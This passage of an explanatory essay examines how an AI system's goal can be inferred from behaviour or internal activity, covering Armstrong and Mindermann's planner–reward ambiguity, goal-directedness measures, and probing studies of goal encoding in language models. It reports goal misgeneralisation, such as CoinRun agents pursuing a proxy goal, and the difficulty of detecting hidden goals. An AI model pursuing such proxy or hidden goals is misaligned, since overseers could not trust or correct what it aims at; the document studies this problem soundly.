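If the strongest version of these ideas is true, almost every learner in our world finds the same concepts simple to represent. This would greatly affect which goals we should expect. Suppose a system has 1,000 natural concepts, any of which could be its goal, and three of them fit all the training data. Each of those three can also be combined with any of the other 999 to make a switching goal like the croin, so 2,997 switching goals fit the data too.

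If all 3,000 fitting goals were equally likely, the intended goal would have a one in 3,000 chance. If training disfavors switching goals so strongly that it never produces them, only the three natural goals remain. If nothing else distinguishes those three, the intended goal has a one in three chance.

Privileged concepts could therefore solve nearly all of Goodman's riddle without making the intended goal the most likely outcome. Showing that the intended goal is simpler than its natural rivals requires a separate argument, based on comparing their concepts with each other rather than with contrived ones. That comparison might favour the proxy. Yellow is an unbroken band in a space of colours and is connected fairly directly to physics. Whether a room is a loading bay depends on what people use it for, and neither Lewis's scale nor Gärdenfors's convexity gives an obvious reason to rank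 this concept above yellow.

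## Reading a goal off behaviour

Asking whether "loading bay" or "yellow floor" is the simpler goal assumes that the trained robot has one of them. An observer can't see a goal directly and has to infer it from where the robot takes its parcels, which requires an assumption about how well the robot pursues whatever goal it has. Observers who make different assumptions can infer different goals, even if they know what the robot would do in every situation.

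### One policy, many goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They divide whatever produces behaviour into two parts. A reward function R represents the goal and assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the system's competence and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

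Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose a parcel robot stops at a junction where a left turn leads to the loading bay and a right turn leads to the canteen. It turns left when the lights are on and right in the dark, and this is its complete policy. Five of the compatible pairs are:

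| Reading | Rewards | Planner | Same goal, flawless planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the bay, errs in the dark | Left 1, right 0 | Picks the highest reward in the light and the lowest in the dark | Always the bay |
| Avoids the bay, errs in the light | Left −1, right 0 | Picks the lowest reward in the light and the highest in the dark | Always the canteen |
| Has no goal | 0 for everything | Turns left in the light and right in the dark, whatever the rewards | No preference |
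| Has a switching goal | 1 for left in the light and right in the dark, otherwise 0 | Always picks the highest reward | Bay in the light, canteen in the dark |
| Has the reverse switching goal | −1 for left in the light and right in the dark, otherwise 0 | Always picks the lowest reward | Canteen in the light, bay in the dark |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate, because anyone can construct them mechanically from any policy. The switching goal resembles the croin, since it is one room in some conditions and another room in others. A robot that pursues a familiar goal with a fault can therefore behave exactly like one that pursues a gruesome goal perfectly.

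This ambiguity is worse than the one about emeralds because more observation cannot resolve it. Someone who digs up an emerald after *t* finds out whether it is green, but here the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast their result with two milder ambiguities. The first is that behaviour doesn't reveal whether every reward has been doubled, which makes no practical difference. The second arises when an observer has seen too few environments, and it can be reduced by looking at more of them.

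Even when two readings of a robot's goal predict the same behaviour, it matters which is right if someone intends to act on them. As the last column of the table shows, engineers who kept the robot's goal and gave it a flawless planner would get a different robot depending on which reading was right. By contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when rival physical theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes and has no practical importance.

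Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show how badly a helper can do when it knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the greatest possible shortfall.

The same doubt applies to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. They may have had the goal of moving right, or they may have had the goal of getting the coin and a planner that ran right wherever the coin was. Langosco and colleagues favoured the first explanation because the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully. This inference relies on a sensible assumption about planners, but the agents' paths do not establish it.

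### Why simplicity does not settle the division

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does the opposite. They measure a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), and reason in three steps:

1. A short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair, by applying the planner to the reward function.
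2. Another short program can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For instance, it can write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then attach a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
3. If the two steps together add at most *c* bits, then K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + *c* for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest.

So no compatible pair can be more than *c* bits simpler than a degenerate one. Reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner reverse it back is also a short operation, so a sensible pair and its opposite, such as the bay-seeker and the bay-avoider, differ in complexity by at most *c* bits.

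The argument depends on the language used for the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a language can be rigged to give the sensible pair the shortest description. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Their proof also shows only that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, even a small *c* could allow a strong preference for one pair over another, though the proof does not show which pair that preference would favour.

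Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this by pointing out how much the sensible account must specify. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to state the size of each error. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even in one person over time. The conjecture is plausible for people but less clearly so for a robot with one simple fault.

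Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that versions of the degenerate pairs remain close to the simplest when the measure includes computing time. Minimising only the reward function's complexity favours the reading with no goal, while minimising only the planner's favours the switching goal. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

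Any ranking of learned goals by simplicity depends on how the policy is divided between goal and planner. A robot's goal has almost no complexity if the planner contains the whole policy, and almost as much as the whole policy if the planner only picks the highest reward. Hubinger took this division as given when he subtracted one network's complexity from another's to leave only the difference between their goals.

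People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs do not come from observation alone. A measure of goal-directedness has to include such assumptions.

### Agents and devices

Measures based on behaviour usually start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in treating a system as having goals to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. Physics predicts a falling stone's path better than the assumption that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "start heating when the temperature falls below this point" are about equally simple.

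*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's observed path, the probability that it is an agent or a device. The agent hypothesis assumes that the system usually takes the best action for some goal but sometimes errs. Langosco and colleagues' later test for goal misgeneralisation also compares an agent with a device.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each score below is the negative logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the triangle's path, so a hypothesis with a lower score explains the path better.

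| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Changes direction partway, if an agent must keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| The same path, if an agent may change its goal | 64.49 | 30.30 |

The last two rows describe the same path and differ only in whether the observer assumes that agents can change goals. The odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device if agents must keep one goal, but about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent if they can change goals.

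The result also depends on the prior probabilities and the list of possible goals. Orseau and colleagues give devices and agents equal prior probability. With that prior, the path straight to the balloon favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one, but an observer who thought devices a thousand times as common would end up undecided. Their list of goals contains only the four balloons, weighted equally. The wall-following triangle might have scored better as an agent if the list had included "stay close to a wall".

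The paper also describes a more general version that includes every computable reward function and gives the simpler ones more weight. This version needs a reference machine to measure description length, so choosing a goal by simplicity again requires choosing a language. The paper describes whether a system is an agent as relative to the observer.

### How well a goal predicts actions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dispense with the list of devices and compare a goal with pure chance. They take a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and imagine a system that chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best available. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses whichever β predicts the real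 system best:

MEG = the highest average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)].

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the right move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

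The formula also allows negative values of β, so a mouse that moves towards the cheese scores the same for wanting cheese as for wanting to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This distinguishes the two goals by assuming that systems are generally better than chance at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

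When the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of candidates, such as every utility function that depends on certain chosen variables. Suppose the robot at the junction is in the dark half the time. If the only variable is the room it reaches, its score is 0, because a utility function that ignores the light makes the same prediction in the light and in the dark, while the robot turns each way half the time. If the variables are the room and the light, its score is 0.69, because the switching goal predicts every turn. The robot therefore has either no detectable goal or the strongest possible one, depending on whether the observer included the light.

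Including too many variables is also a problem. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's switching-goal construction in another form. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the actions out of the list of variables. They also mention penalising complex utility functions, but goal attribution would then depend on a measure of simplicity, and ranking the resulting goals by simplicity would use that measure twice.

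The score also depends on how broadly one states the goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested a system on a small grid with a cliff, enlarging the target area from one square to four. The score for reaching the target area fell as the area grew, because it became easier to reach by accident. But the highest score over all utility functions stayed high, because the system always headed for the nearest target squares, and the goal of reaching just those squares predicted its path better.

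On the CoinRun training levels, the measure would give nearly the same score to "get the coin" and "reach the end wall", since the two goals predict nearly the same moves there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones. But such changes, like moving the coin, can test only the goals that someone has thought to distinguish.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

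In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use arguments of varying strength to conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

If the mouse's maze contains no cheese, or if every route leads into the same black hole, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard think the black-hole case shows that the verdict depends on how we formalise the situation. But if every move leads to the same utility, MacDermott and colleagues' formula predicts random choice and gives a score of 0. This seems right, because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about what it wants when its choices make no difference.

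The argument from granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal that may fit the same behaviour. Experiments can separate particular candidates, for example by swapping the cheese for another yellow object, but no finite series of experiments can rule out every alternative. This is Goodman's riddle applied to the mouse's choices instead of the colour of emeralds.

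The philosopher Steve Petersen discusses a similar case in *Machines learning values* (2020), in which a frog snaps at a small dark metal ball. We can say either that it mistook the ball for a fly or that it correctly detected a small dark moving thing. If the frog also responded to warmth, smell and sound, and moved away from places full of metal balls, fewer readings would remain plausible. Petersen quotes Dennett's view that such additions eventually fix the interpretation "practically (but never in principle)". The CoinRun agents, which saw only a screen and could do little except run and jump, are closer to the first frog.

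Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether goals can be detected inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly.

The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the classifier could not tell the two groups apart from a list of weights, in which the same function can appear in many different forms. A network's weights and wiring determine its answer to every input, so anyone could tell the groups apart by running the networks on examples of both tasks, provided that the tasks call for different answers. The paper acknowledges that the classifier's own bias may explain its failure.

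Another of their cases is a mouse that learns to search for cheese but represents it only as something yellow. They use this to argue that a goal need not lie wholly inside the system, since the surroundings partly define it. The mouse is in the same position as a parcel robot with the yellow-floor goal. Saying that the mouse is directed towards cheese describes its training environment, but saying that it is directed towards yellow things is better for predicting new behaviour, such as what it will do when someone offers it a lemon.

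A measure can also depend on a framework and still be objective. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, once observers agree on the candidate goals, the variables and the test environments, the score is a matter of fact. The paper does show that a goal can never be read off behaviour alone, so reports of what a system wants should state which candidate goals the researchers considered. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this position, since they accept that such measures can be useful if researchers make their assumptions explicit.

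### Evidence from inside the system

Two systems with the same policy can work differently inside. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. If she ran on a program that estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, she would seem to want the money. If the program instead estimated her chances from Bob's confident manner and called when they were bad, she would seem to want to lose. But inferring her goal from the program works only if its variables stand for what their names suggest, and a brain or a neural network has no variable names.

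In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids towards a goal square. In some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. This behaviour fits a weak goal of collecting keys, but it also fits a model whose only goal is to reach the square and whose planning gets distracted by keys. Internal evidence can help show whether such behaviour comes from a goal or a mistake.

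Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict something about the situation from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal square, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If the map puts the goal square in the wrong place and the model heads there, the natural reading is that the model has the right goal but a false belief about where the square is. Its behaviour alone would not distinguish this from a different goal. But a probe for the goal square cannot reveal a goal the researchers did not think to look for.

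Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, went further by moving a goal from one context to another. They gave a coding model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. Then they searched its attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones, for those that held the next task, and selected 122.

When the researchers copied the output of these heads from a Python program into a half-written C++ program, the model carried out the copied task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The copied signal specified what to do but not how to do it, which is roughly the difference between a goal and a planner. When they fed the signal into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was under way, the answer matched the next task over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began writing it.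 Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

This is limited evidence about hidden goals. Every task was written out in the prompt, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading it there instead of carrying the goal forward from word to word. The model still largely worked when the researchers blocked every upper-layer head except the 122 from reading the task. But blocking only those 122 did little harm, and performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250. So the signal isn't confined to one set of heads that any search would find.

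The experiments also did not include two goals that agreed throughout training, and such a pair brings back the problem of naming. Suppose the parcel robot's network stores its two signals, *b* for the kind of room and *y* for the floor colour, each +1 or −1 as before. In every training warehouse, *b* equals *y*. If one researcher trains a probe to detect loading bays and another uses the same method to train one to detect yellow floors, they will have identical data and get identical probes. To find out which feature the probe detects, someone has to show the network a grey bay or a yellow canteen, as in a behavioural test.

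Suppose someone does this and finds that the robot's deliveries depend on *b* alone. Researchers can confirm it by changing *b* inside the network and watching where the robot goes, and the result does not depend on what they call *b*. In the feature basis (*b*, *y*), the robot's goal uses one feature. The same internal state can also be described on the rotated axes *s* = (*b* + *y*)/√2 and *d* = (*b* − *y*)/√2. In that basis, *b* = (*s* + *d*)/√2, so the same goal uses two features, while a goal that follows *s* uses one.

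Both researchers will predict the same deliveries and the same effects from any change to the network's state. They will still disagree about which goal is simpler, unless something about the network favours one set of axes. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to a network's hidden states, using utility functions that depend on those states. The choice of variables decided whether the robot at the junction had a goal, and in a network's hidden states it would become a choice of internal features.
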